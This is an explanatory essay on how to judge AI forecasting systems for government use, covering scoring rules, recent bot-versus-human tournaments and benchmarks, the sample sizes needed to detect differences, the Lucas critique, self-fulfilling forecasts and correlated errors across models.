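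Suppose the ministry scores 100 forecasts and 30 of the events happen. One forecaster states 30% every time. A second splits the questions into halves, stating 10% for each question in the first half and 50% for each in the second. Five events happen in the first half and 25 in the second. A third forecaster uses the same halves but exaggerates, stating 0% and 80%. The last column applies the ministry's 20% threshold, counting 20 million for each payment and 100 million for each loss the ministry fails to prevent.

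| Stated probabilities | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% every time | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 2,000 million |
| 10% or 50% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 1,500 million |
| 0% or 80% | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 1,500 million |

The forecaster who always states 30% is perfectly calibrated but tells the ministry nothing beyond the base rate. The exaggerating forecaster has the worst Brier score of the three but saves the ministry 500 million, because 0% and 80% fall on the right sides of the threshold. The ministry can also correct for exaggeration once it notices that events forecast at 80% happen half the time, but it can't correct for a lack of resolution. It should therefore ask for all three parts of the score, not just the total.

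A base rate can be surprisingly hard to beat. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models 3,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, with no search tool and no background. On the half that resolved from mid-2025 onwards, stating the base rate every time would have scored 0.216. Four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, while the small Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.234, worse than the base rate. Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than the older Opus 4.1. (By the researchers' own list of training cutoffs, all of these questions postdate the training text of only one Claude model, Opus 4.1, which had the best score anyway.)

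Models without search don't have access to current news, so these results are weak evidence of how well a system with search would forecast. The main live contests let models search.

### Bots against professional forecasters

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which bots, programs built around one or more language models, compete on the same questions as its Pros, people it selects for their forecasting records. It compares the two sides with a logarithmic score. On each question, the bots receive

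100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ Pros' probability)

where both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. Suppose the bots give an event 60% and the Pros give it 75%. If the event happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.60/0.75), or −22. If it doesn't, the relevant probabilities are 40% and 25%, and the bots score +47. Zero means that both sides did equally well.

The logarithmic score penalises confident errors much more than the Brier score, which squares the error. If an event happens after the bots gave it 1% and the Pros 10%, the bots' Brier score is worse by 0.17, about the same gap as if the bots had given it 40% and the Pros 56%. On the logarithmic score, the bots trail the Pros by 230 points in the first case and 34 in the second. A ministry that worries most about hearing "1%" just before a crisis should look at the logarithmic score as well.

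Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* covers a tournament held from January to April 2026. The 173 bots answered 297 questions that were later scored, on subjects from Tesla's deliveries to the price of petrol, and ten Pro forecasters answered 99 of them. The organisers picked the ten bots that had done best on the questions the Pros did not answer and combined their forecasts, taking the median for yes-or-no questions. If they had picked the team on the shared questions, it would have included some bots that were merely lucky there.

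The Pros had three days per question and could discuss it with one another. The bots had only the last hour and a half of that period, which gave them the advantage of the latest news, but they could not see the Pros' forecasts.

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports the following tournament. The table gives the bot team's average score in each season.

| Season | Bots' average score | 95% interval |
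|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The summer interval is calculated from the reported p-value of 0.935. This p-value means that if the two sides were really equal, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 93.5% of the time. The sides may still differ, because the interval also allows a six-point lead for either.

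If the Pros gave the actual outcome a 50% probability, a score of −20 corresponds to the bots giving it 41%, and a score of −1.25 corresponds to 49.4%. That is a large improvement in under a year, but the change from spring to summer could easily be due to chance (p = 0.784).

Other details favour the Pros a little more. In spring they beat the bots on 64% of the questions, and the average was close only because many of the bots' wins were larger. Nine of the ten Pros outscored every bot. In summer, four did, and Pros took six of the top ten places. The spring bots did worse than the Pros on yes-or-no questions (−2.5) and better on numeric ones (+3.5), but only 27 questions were numeric, and Metaculus advises against reading much into the difference.

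The bots in the winning team also differ from what an official gets by opening a chat window. The spring winner, GreeneiBot2, ran several research programs in parallel and combined forecasts from repeated runs. Metaculus's own bots gave one fixed prompt to many different models, and the best of them came 18th. In all eight of Metaculus's paired comparisons, the version of a model that reasoned for longer scored higher. GPT-5.1's score against the other Metaculus bots rose from 4.6 to 11.3 with more reasoning, a larger difference than most of those between companies' models. Changing the search provider made no clear difference.

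Adding more bots did not help beyond about ten. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1 against the Pros, as Wilson reports, compared with −0.26 for the top ten. An institution that averages every model it can rent may therefore do worse than one that first finds out which few are good. (Models also make the same mistakes as one another, which limits the value of averaging even good ones.)

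Results from the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to the public, also suggest that specialised systems have improved quickly. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in August 2026. A year earlier, de Neufville wrote that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, but now thinks they are close. That view is not neutral, because de Neufville works with Preseen, a company that makes such agents, but anyone can check the leaderboard. A single model with a fixed prompt does less well. *AI forecasting in 2026*, another Metaculus analysis, reports that Metaculus's bot based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd among the 54 people who answered most of the questions in the spring cup.

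### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

The most widely quoted comparison is with superforecasters, people selected for exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which tests AI systems on two kinds of question. A program generates dataset questions from published series such as exchange rates and economic statistics. Market questions come from forecasting sites and are more often about one-off events. Entrants to the main contest may use search, several models or any other method.

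In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model review the reasoning. Tests of whether each system's accuracy differed from the superforecasters' gave p-values of 0.41 for Cassi, 0.15 and 0.16 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

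This came sooner than the Forecasting Research Institute had expected. Its earlier post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, reported that superforecasters were ahead by 0.017 Brier points and projected that LLMs would match them in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

The superforecasters and the latest models have answered no questions in common, because the superforecasters gave their forecasts in July 2024 and the models answered later questions. To compare them, the institute adjusts each score for the difficulty of the question. On a market question, it subtracts the squared error of the market price from the forecaster's squared error, so a negative score means the forecaster did better than the market. For example, if the market price was 70% and the event happened, the market's squared error was 0.09. A forecaster who said 80%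 had a squared error of 0.04, which gives an adjusted score of −0.05.

The Forecasting Research Institute published caveats with the result. The comparison extrapolates from 2024, which becomes less reliable with time, the ranking may change as more questions resolve, and the intervals overlap so much that the results fit parity better than a lead for AI. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December. After talking to people at the institute, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* on November 19 that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions. The essay still linked to the July result for ForecastBench. Alexander also put general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind the specialised systems.

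### Objections from the superforecasters' side

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, replied within days in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the human baseline dates from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. The superforecasters in that exercise worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although they normally discuss and update them. The company cites randomised trials in which teams consistently beat individuals.

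This is a fair objection to the claim that AI has caught up with superforecasters at their best. But the human score on ForecastBench is the median of a group, which removes many individual errors. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* made the opposite objection, that comparing one model with the median of a crowd is unfair to the model. The human benchmark is probably stronger than one superforecaster but weaker than a team of them working together.

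Good Judgment also argues that many market questions can be answered mostly from data. One asks whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record, which a program with climate data can answer well. The company's clients ask about new political situations where little data exists. This distinction is relevant to the finance ministry, but it can also support using a model there, because regional unemployment data go back decades.

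Good Judgment's third objection is that models may copy the market. The institute had itself reported a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the market prices in its prompts. Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* backtest, with controls for the training cutoff, in which an AI system forecast Federal Reserve decisions about as well as the market did. The system's written reasons showed that it relied heavily on market trackers.

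Good Judgment's evidence that its forecasters beat the market on rate decisions is weaker than it sounds. The company notes that they gave a 100% chance to a rate cut in September 2025, when the market was in the low 90s. The cut happened, so they beat the market's Brier score for that meeting by less than 0.01. Under logarithmic scoring, a wrong forecast of 100% receives an infinite penalty, and one correct forecast can't show that such confidence was justified. The company also cites Metaculus's statement that Metaculus's Pros had led "by a large margin". This was true of most earlier seasons, but Metaculus published the much closer spring result several weeks later.

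### Did anyone beat the market price?

For each market question, entrants see the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. An entrant that repeats this price will do fairly well. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of 423,396 forecasts, found that 442 of 527 entries scored significantly worse than the market. None scored significantly better after a correction for the number of tests.

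The correction matters because a contest with hundreds of entries will produce some winners by luck. Of the 527 entries, 90 were not clearly worse than the market. If none of those 90 had a real advantage, about two would still look significantly better than the market by chance. Exactly two did: Cassi's system (adjusted score −0.0220) and the superforecasters' median (−0.0173).

Dominus argues that the superforecasters and Cassi should be tested without the correction, because others had singled them out before the analysis. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark from the beginning. The argument is much weaker for Cassi, because the institute picked out its system in July for having come top on largely the same data.

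The headline finding is also harsher than it first appears, because the scores compare each entrant with the price on the day forecasts were due, not with the older price in the prompt. The later price was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084, so an entrant could improve on the price in the prompt and still fail to beat the later one. By Dominus's estimate, 69 of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard scored better than copying the older price would have, although this count has no significance test. Entrants with a search tool could have looked up a newer price. The institute told Dominus that this is why it uses the later price as the reference.

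The institute's own simple models, which have no such tools, did much better when given the market price. On the Brier Index, where constant 50% forecasts score 50 and perfect ones score 100, the typical model scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Repeating the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so on balance the models' adjustments made the forecasts worse. It makes sense for officials to start from the market price where one exists, and to judge a forecasting system by how much it improves on that price. The ministry's regional question has no market, so a score that depends on having a price is weak evidence of how a system would do on it.

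A forecaster's index value can also change after the forecasts are made. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* correctly reported in April that superforecasters led the best AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August, Dominus found, the superforecasters' figure had dropped to 75.6, although their two-year-old forecasts had not changed. The index depends on the average difficulty of all the market questions, which had risen by 37%. Index values should therefore only be compared with others from the same day, and anyone quoting one should give its date.

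More AI forecasts can't settle whether AI has reached parity with superforecasters, because the human score is too uncertain. The superforecasters' market score is based on 57 resolved questions and has a 95% interval from −0.0354 to −0.0016, or 0.017 either way. That margin is more than three times the 0.005 gap between their score and Cassi's, and it would remain even if Cassi's true score were known exactly. Good Judgment predicts that a new round will only "reset the clock", but a larger set of human forecasts would at least narrow the interval, and would help most if both sides answered the same questions.

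### Nowcasts of sixteen economic indicators

*Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* is closer to a ministry's or central bank's work than either contest, since neither is mainly about economics. It introduces LiveMacroEval, a live test of models' nowcasts for sixteen US indicators, including economic growth, consumer prices, retail sales, unemployment and housing starts. Over six months, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two Qwen3 models searched the web and produced a new estimate every hour until each release. The releases ran from December 2025 to early May 2026.

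The researchers compared the models with a simple statistical forecast, nowcasts from five regional Federal Reserve banks, and the Bloomberg consensus, the median estimate of a panel of professional economists. The consensus is hard to beat. A model could find the consensus online and repeat it, but three tests showed no sign of copying.

Sixteen indicators in different units don't add up to one number, so the researchers used the stock market to weight them. Share prices move within minutes when a figure differs from the consensus, and past data show by how much for each indicator. From a model's estimate, the researchers calculate how the market should move if the estimate is right. They then compare this with the actual movement, from five minutes before the release to thirty minutes after. The consensus implies no surprise and hence no movement. The score is

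(*C* − *M*) / (*C* + *M*)

where *C* is the sum of squared errors for the consensus and *M* is the same sum for the model. A score above zero means the model did better than the consensus.

For example, suppose a model forecasts inflation above the consensus, implying that share prices will fall by 0.5%, and they fall by 0.4%. The model's squared error is 0.1², or 0.01. The consensus implies no change in share prices, so its squared error is 0.4², or 0.16. On that release alone, the model would score 0.15/0.17, or 0.88.

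GPT-5 scored +0.004 over all the indicators, tying with the consensus. The other three models scored somewhat lower. Two of them still beat the simple statistical forecast, and Qwen3-80B matched it. Despite the overall tie, results differed greatly between groups of indicators.

| Group | Examples | Models compared with the Bloomberg consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Supply and production | Economic growth, industrial production | Better, with GPT-5 ahead |
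| Housing | Building permits, home sales | Better, with Qwen3-235B ahead |
| Labour market | Payrolls, unemployment rate | About the same |
| Demand and inflation | Consumer prices, retail sales | Worse, except GPT-5, which was about level |

Consumer prices, retail sales and the Federal Reserve's preferred price index accounted for 87% of the average model's shortfall. The researchers suggest that economists have concentrated on inflation for so long that a model can add little, while housing and production have frequent smaller data releases that a model can incorporate hour by hour. Both explanations are plausible, but the study did not test them.

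Share prices also move for reasons unrelated to the release, which can keep scores near zero even for accurate forecasts. If surprises in the figures explained a tenth of the movement in these short windows, a model that knew every figure in advance would score only about 0.05. A tie at +0.004 therefore doesn't rule out real differences in accuracy. The weights also reflect what matters to shareholders, so a housing ministry would want to see the errors for housing alone.

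The second measure uses simulated bets. Every hour, a trader puts one dollar on the Polymarket range that contains the model's current estimate, so the model profits when it is right and the market is wrong. On economic growth, all four models made money and three did better than the Atlanta Fed's nowcast, but the New York Fed's nowcast beat all four. On unemployment, the best model did better than the Chicago Fed. On consumer prices, the Cleveland Fed and the Bloomberg consensus beat every model.

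These results are less solid than they look. GPT-5 placed 1,423 bets in one of the windows for economic growth, but a single published figure decided all of them. The growth result as a whole seems to rest on one release, because the comparison covers only the target months of February and March, which are in the same quarter. Even the main test had fewer than about eighty releases. The researchers list the small number of events as a limitation, along with the restriction to the United States.

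In July and August 2026, the researchers tested three set-ups of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The plain version scored −0.080, a version with a financial data tool scored −0.055, and a team in which one copy researched and another verified scored +0.020. The plain version predicted surprises about one and a half times as large as those that occurred, and got their direction right only 38% of the time. The team predicted much smaller surprises and got the direction right 54% of the time. The two months included only about thirty releases, so neither percentage is clearly different from chance.

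A model that disagrees with the consensus beats it only if it is right about the direction and doesn't overshoot by too much. If the consensus for inflation is 3.0% and the actual figure is 3.2%, the model's estimate has to lie between 3.0% and 3.4%. A model that is unsure of the direction should therefore stay close to the consensus, and the team's smaller surprises may be most of the reason it did better.

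### How many questions a comparison needs

Suppose the ministry asks its AI model and its statistical model the same questions and subtracts one Brier score from the other on each. The number of independent questions it needs to detect a true average difference *d* is

*n* = ((1.96 + 0.84) × *s* / *d*)²

where *s* is the standard deviation of the per-question difference. The 1.96 gives a two-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

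A reasonable value for *s* is 0.15. If two forecasters are 15 points apart on every question, like the bots at 60% and the Pros at 75%, the difference between their Brier scores has a standard deviation of roughly this size. To detect a Brier difference of 0.01, the ministry needs (2.8 × 0.15/0.01)², or about 1,760 questions.

| True difference in Brier score | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 71 |
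| 0.02 | 441 |
| 0.01 | 1,764 |
| 0.005 | 7,056 |

A difference of 0.01 matters because it is the penalty for being 10 points off on every question, and an error that size can move the ministry's forecast from 25% to 15% and reverse the payment decision. But at one forecast per quarter, collecting 1,764 forecasts would take 441 years.

The interval for the spring Metaculus tournament implies a standard deviation of about 18 points per question. By the same calculation, detecting a true gap of 1.25 points would take around 1,650 questions, or nearly seventeen tournaments of that size.

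Forecasts for several regions in the same quarter are not independent. If the ministry forecasts ten regions each quarter and the differences between the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.3 across regions, the ten questions provide as much information as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 2.7, independent ones. Questions on unrelated subjects or from different periods add more information than extra regions in the same quarter.

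### A gap that isn't significant can still be real

With 100 questions and a standard deviation of 0.15, a test has only about a 10% chance of detecting a true Brier difference of 0.01. About nine times out of ten, evaluators would report that the two forecasters were statistically indistinguishable, although one was better. Smaller tests miss the difference even more often, so a vendor who wants to announce parity with experts has a reason to keep the test short.

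In the fourth quarter of 2024, the bots on Metaculus trailed the Pros by 8.9 points, and the interval around that gap just included zero. Treating "no significant difference" as parity would mean the bots had already caught up, but they lost the next two seasons by 17.7 and 20 points. Metaculus warns against treating the spring result as a tie.

Claiming equality requires deciding beforehand how large a gap would matter, then showing that the whole interval lies inside that margin. The spring tournament's interval, −4.87 to 2.37, supports equivalence with a five-point margin but not a three-point one, because the bots might be almost five points worse. The summer interval is too wide even for the five-point margin. The p-value of 0.41 on ForecastBench can't establish equality, because it doesn't show how large the gap could be.

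For an interval of 0.01 either way on the Brier score, the ministry would need about 860 independent questions. It could manage perhaps 200 in a year by asking about things that resolve quickly, such as monthly figures, company closures and vacancy numbers. With 200 questions it can detect a difference of about 0.03, which is the gap between two models if one is exactly right on every question and the other is always 17 points off. So a year of live scoring can identify a bad forecaster, but it won't show which of two good ones is better.

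## When a good forecasting record does not carry over

Suppose the finance ministry scores its model for several years and finds it well calibrated. Officials will want to ask it harder questions, such as whether a wage subsidy would keep the region's unemployment below 6%. The record is weaker evidence for the model's answers to such questions than it looks, because it comes from a question whose answer did not depend on the ministry's decision. The support payment compensates the region for a loss without changing the unemployment rate, whereas a wage subsidy is meant to change it.

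### The outcome of the policy not chosen

If the ministry pays the subsidy, it never learns what unemployment would have been without it. A conditional forecast gives the probability of high unemployment in regions where the ministry pays, whereas the effect of the subsidy is the difference that paying makes in the same region. High unemployment can be more likely in subsidised regions than in others even if the subsidy reduces it, because ministries tend to subsidise the regions that worry them most.

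Suppose a ministry has dealt with 200 regions, half of them fragile.

| | Regions | Subsidised | Risk with subsidy | Risk without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile | 100 | 80 | 40% | 50% |
| Robust | 100 | 20 | 5% | 10% |

Unemployment passes 6% in 33 of the 100 subsidised regions (32 fragile and one robust) and in 18 of the 100 unsubsidised regions (ten fragile and eight robust). A model whose only input is whether a region received the subsidy should therefore forecast a 33% risk with it and an 18% risk without it. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but an official who subtracts one from the other will conclude that the subsidy raises the risk by 15 percentage points, when it lowers the risk everywhere.

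A model that also has data on which regions are fragile can compare regions that are similarly fragile. That works only if the files contain everything that led officials to choose the regions they did, and some of it may have been said only in a telephone call. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because even with 20,000 regions the ministry would get the same misleading 33% and 18%, only more precisely.

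Scoring has the same limitation. If the model forecasts 35% with the subsidy and 60% without, and the ministry pays the subsidy, nobody can ever score the 60% forecast. The simulated Federal Reserve committee has the same problem when its makers ask how political pressure would change a decision.

Drawing lots solves the problem in principle. If chance decides which fragile regions get the subsidy, the two groups differ only by luck apart from the subsidy, and the gap between their outcomes estimates its effect. But a trial with the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 40% needs about 385 regions in each group, more than most countries have. By contrast, a benefits office that wants to know whether a reminder letter reduces errors can randomise thousands of claimants in a month.

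If everyone must eventually get a policy, the ministry can stagger its introduction. Suppose half the regions start this January and the rest a year later. If unemployment rises by 0.4 points in the first group and 0.7 in the second, the estimated effect is a reduction of 0.3 points. This assumes that unemployment would otherwise have risen equally in both groups, which is more believable if a lottery decided the order, and that firms in the second group don't postpone hiring until their own subsidy arrives. Neither method works for a national interest rate.

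A ministry that dislikes lotteries can hold them only when the decision is close. If high unemployment costs 100 million and the subsidy costs 8 million, the subsidy is worth paying when it lowers the risk by more than 8 percentage points. Where the model estimates a reduction of 7 to 9 points, choosing by lot loses at most 1 million on average if the estimate is right. The results let the ministry score forecasts for both options, but only for regions where the decision is similarly close.

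The ministry's own economists have never seen the outcome of the policy not chosen either, so this is no reason to prefer their judgement to the model's. The model's record does carry over to predicting what will happen if the ministry continues as usual, which is useful for policy.

### When people respond to the new rule

Past data can mislead even about a policy a country has used before, because people change their behaviour when they expect a different policy. In his 1976 essay *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, Robert Lucas argued that the features that make a model good at short-term forecasting are "unrelated to quantitative policy evaluation". Economists call this argument the Lucas critique.

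One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. The leading estimates of the time treated every change in the credit as permanent, but governments wanted a temporary credit that would bring purchases forward in a recession. Suppose, for example, that a machine costs 1,000 and loses 15% of its value in a year, and that the firm's cost of capital is 14%. Ignoring profit taxes, using the machine for a year costs the firm 1,140 − 850, or 290. A permanent 10% credit lowers the price of machines both now and next year, so this cost falls by a tenth, to 261. If the credit lasts only this year, the firm pays 900 for a machine that will be worth 850 next year, when buyers pay full price again, so the cost falls to 1,026 − 850, or 176. The temporary credit saves the firm 114 instead of 29, which gives it a much stronger reason to buy now.

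Lucas worked out how far the standard estimate would fall short if governments switched the credit on and off and firms knew the odds. The true effect of switching it on, divided by the standard estimate, is

[1 + *r* + (*q* − *p*)(1 − *d*)] / (*r* + *d*)

where *r* is the cost of capital, *d* is the yearly loss of value, *q* is the chance that a credit now off will be on next year, and *p* is the chance that a credit now on will stay on. With a credit that is typically off for five years and on for one, *q* is 0.2 and *p* is 0, and the ratio is 1.31/0.29, or about 4.5. If the credit came and went almost every year, the ratio would be about 7. Lucas assumed that firms adjust fully within a year, and thought that a more realistic delay would probably bring the 4.5 down somewhat.

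In the essay, Lucas mainly argued against the belief that a country could permanently lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. In his account, firms produce more when prices rise faster than the firms expected. While average inflation is steady, the data show a stable link between inflation and output. If average inflation then rises, output returns to its earlier level once people expect the higher rate.

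A language model learns from text about how people behaved under earlier rules, so Lucas's critique applies to it too. More data from before a rule changes only describes the old behaviour more exactly. Data from after the change does help, and Lucas expected economists to be able to assess stable rules that everyone understands. A language model has one advantage over the equations Lucas criticised, because it can work through how a firm would respond to a credit that expires in December. That reasoning may well be good, but a record of forecasting quarterly unemployment doesn't show whether it is.

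People may change their behaviour in response to how the ministry uses the model. If local politicians learn that the ministry pays whenever the model's figure passes 20%, they have a reason to issue gloomy press releases, which will be fed into the model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) treats deliberate changes to a model's inputs as one form of a broader problem, in which using a model changes the data it is supposed to predict.

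### Forecasts that change the outcome

Suppose a bank has a 2% chance of failing this year if its depositors stay calm and a 99% chance if they rush to withdraw their money. They will rush if the central bank publishes a forecast above 20%. Published forecasts of 2% and 99% would therefore both be accurate. The 99% forecast would have the better expected Brier score, 0.0099 against 0.0196, because the run it causes makes the bank's failure nearly certain.

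The sociologist Robert Merton, who coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 (*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, 2009), illustrated it with an invented bank run. Machine-learning researchers use the term "performative prediction" when a forecast influences its own target. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) point out that a forecaster can then be accurate either by learning how the world works or by steering it towards outcomes that are easier to predict.

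The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this influence makes accurate public forecasts of the economy impossible. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon replied in 1954 that at least one forecast will still come true after publication if the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps. Suppose the depositors react gradually, so that each percentage point in the published forecast adds 0.8 points to the bank's 2% risk. Publishing the honest private estimate of 2% raises the risk to 3.6%, so that forecast is too low. Publishing a forecast of 10% adds eight points and raises the risk to 10%, which makes the forecast correct.

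Forecasts can also prompt action that makes them wrong, and people often want them for this reason. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of predicting an illness in time to prevent it, and notes that acting on predictions can reduce a model's measured accuracy. Suppose a region's risk of unemployment above 6% is 30% without a wage subsidy and 10% with it, and the ministry pays the subsidy whenever the forecast risk is above 20%. If the model forecasts 30%, the ministry pays and unemployment passes 6% only 10% of the time. The model looks badly calibrated even though its warnings led the ministry to reduce the risk. If someone then corrects the forecast to 10%, the ministry stops paying and the risk returns to 30%. No forecast can match the resulting risk, because any forecast above 20% lowers the risk to 10% and any other forecast leaves it at 30%.

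Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster who can choose at random between forecasts can be calibrated no matter how people respond. In the ministry's case, the model could toss a coin to choose between 19.9% and 20.1%. The ministry would pay half the time, and unemployment would pass 6% in 20% of cases. An auditor who rounded the forecasts to whole percentages would find them perfectly calibrated, even though a coin toss decided who got the subsidy.

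In Perdomo's own example, the probability of the event is always within one percentage point of the forecast. Forecasts close to 50% pass the calibration tests but have an average squared error (Brier score) of about 0.25, the worst possible in this example. A forecast of 0% or 100% would have an error of about 0.01. Someone who saw only forecasts and outcomes might think the calibrated forecaster was "just a great predictor". Calibration therefore can't show whether a forecaster who influences events is useful, and the bank run shows that a low Brier score can't either.

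How much this matters depends on who sees the forecast and what they do with it. The record of an internal forecast that prompts no action can be interpreted in the usual way, as can the record of one that triggers only the ministry's support payment. At the other extreme, *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) cites the property website Zillow, whose price estimates directly affect what houses sell for, so part of their accuracy may come from that effect. Central banks' published forecasts have always had some influence on the outcomes they predict, whoever made them.

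The practical remedy is to ask the model for two forecasts, one if the ministry acts and one if it doesn't, then record what the ministry did and score only the matching forecast. More data closes this gap if the ministry sometimes decides whether to act for reasons unrelated to the region's prospects, as when it draws lots.

### The inflation that forecasters missed in 2021

A forecaster's record in calm years may be a poor guide to its accuracy in the year that matters most. *Who Saw It Coming?* (Stevanović, 2026) examines US inflation in 2021, which almost all forecasters underestimated. The table gives averages for the year. The first three forecasters revised their figures during the year, while the statistical models used data only up to December 2020.

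| | Inflation in 2021 |
|---|---|
| Actual | 6.93% |
| Survey of Professional Forecasters | 3.89% |
| Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee (a different price index) | 3.83% |
| Congressional Budget Office | 2.65% |
| Five machine-learning models, average | 3.00% |
| Simple statistical model, data from 1960 | 3.52% |
| The same model, data from 1973 to 1980 only | 6.19% |

The machine-learning models used about 128 economic series but did worse than the simple model, which used only past inflation. Stevanović concludes that the choice of data mattered more than the sophistication of the model. Decades of low inflation dominated the data, so every method predicted that inflation would stay low. Re-estimating the simple model on the years of the 1970s oil shocks removed most of the error.

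The explanation is convincing, but the remedy is less so. It depends on someone recognising in advance that the coming year will resemble the 1970s. Stevanović argues that supply-chain pressure and rising commodity prices were already signs of this in December 2020. In a test on 1979, one version of the approach forecast inflation of 12.92%, against an actual 12.45%, but another forecast 7.71%, slightly worse than making no adjustment. Inflation surged in both test years, so the results don't show how often the method would wrongly predict a surge in a calm year.

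Stevanović then tested whether language models show the same dependence on history by giving Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT-4o the data available at four dates in 2021. Some prompts assigned the model the role of an economist who had worked since the early 1970s, and others the role of one who started in the mid-2000s. With the January data, the "experienced" persona forecast 3.87% for the year and the "young" one 2.42%. The gap peaked at 1.70 percentage points in April and shrank to 0.38 by October. A prompt with no persona gave results in between.

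Both models' training text included the events of 2021, so their forecasts are suspect. Stevanović relies instead on the gap between the two personas' forecasts, assuming that memory of the outcome shifts both equally and so cancels out. That assumption could fail, because the experienced persona's prompt mentions the oil embargo and stagflation of the 1970s, which articles about 2021 also discuss. Stevanović replies that memory could hardly explain why the gap narrowed during the year. But most of the narrowing occurred because, by October, nine of the twelve months were already in the data and identical for both personas. For the three months still to be forecast, the gap averaged about 1.5 points, about the same as in January.

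The experiment shows that a short biography in the prompt can move an inflation forecast by more than a point, but not that the young persona learned faster or that memory played no part. A ministry can ask for separate forecasts based on two or three named precedents and treat a wide spread as a warning. It shouldn't expect too much from this, since even the experienced persona's January forecast was three points too low.

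### How long a clean record has to be

Rare serious errors take a long time to show up in a record. The approximation statisticians call the rule of three applies to decisions as it does to a clean sample of claims. If no decision has gone seriously wrong, the 95% upper limit on the rate of serious errors is roughly 3 divided by the number of independent decisions. After 300 decisions without a serious error, the rate is probably below 1%. A rate-setting committee that meets eight times a year, as many do, would need 37.5 years to make that many decisions. After two years without a serious error, the upper limit would still be about 17%.

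Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that the decisions are independent and that future conditions will resemble past ones. If a crisis has a 5% chance of starting in any year, there is a 60% chance that ten years will pass without one (0.95¹⁰). A model that would fail in every crisis could easily have a ten-year record without a failure, and few models stay in use for even two years.

Human experts can't meet this standard either. A central bank governor who takes part in 64 decisions over eight years without a serious error has shown only that their rate of serious errors is probably below about 4.6%. An institution that demanded 300 decisions without a serious error from a model, and nothing comparable from its governor, would be applying a double standard.

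More data closes this gap, but much faster for some institutions than for others. A benefits office may make 300 decisions in a morning. Twenty central banks that pooled their records would have 160 decisions a year, and far fewer independent ones, because a worldwide shock would affect all the banks. Institutions can also test a model on invented crises, whose outcomes can't be in its training data. These tests can reveal weaknesses, but they cover only the crises that somebody thought to invent.

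### Many institutions, the same few models

Human experts face all of these difficulties too, but shared errors are a greater problem with AI because thousands of institutions can consult the same few models. Suppose ten banks each have a 5% chance of badly misjudging the property market. The chance that all ten misjudge it together is practically zero if they judge independently, but 5% if they all follow one model. Each bank's own record looks the same either way, so no bank can detect the danger by checking its own forecasts.

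Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope, because their errors can be strongly correlated. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The average correlation between pairs of models' errors was 0.77, and it was 0.78 after excluding 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. All three models also tended to overestimate the chance of a "yes".

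With a correlation of 0.77, three equally good forecasters are equivalent to 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2, independent ones. Spiro gives about 1.3, which is the formula's upper limit for any number of such models.

Shared bias is only one possible source of the 0.77 correlation, because an event that nobody could have foreseen makes every forecaster err in the same direction. Two people who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any information. Spiro contrasts the 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among people, but those figures come from earlier research on different questions, so the true difference may be smaller. The models are also old, had no search tool and were much less accurate than the Metaculus community. The best systems have since largely closed that gap, judging by the 2026 tournaments. Better accuracy doesn't show that newer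 models' errors are less alike, and the high agreement among 15 models on economists' policy questions gives some reason to doubt it.

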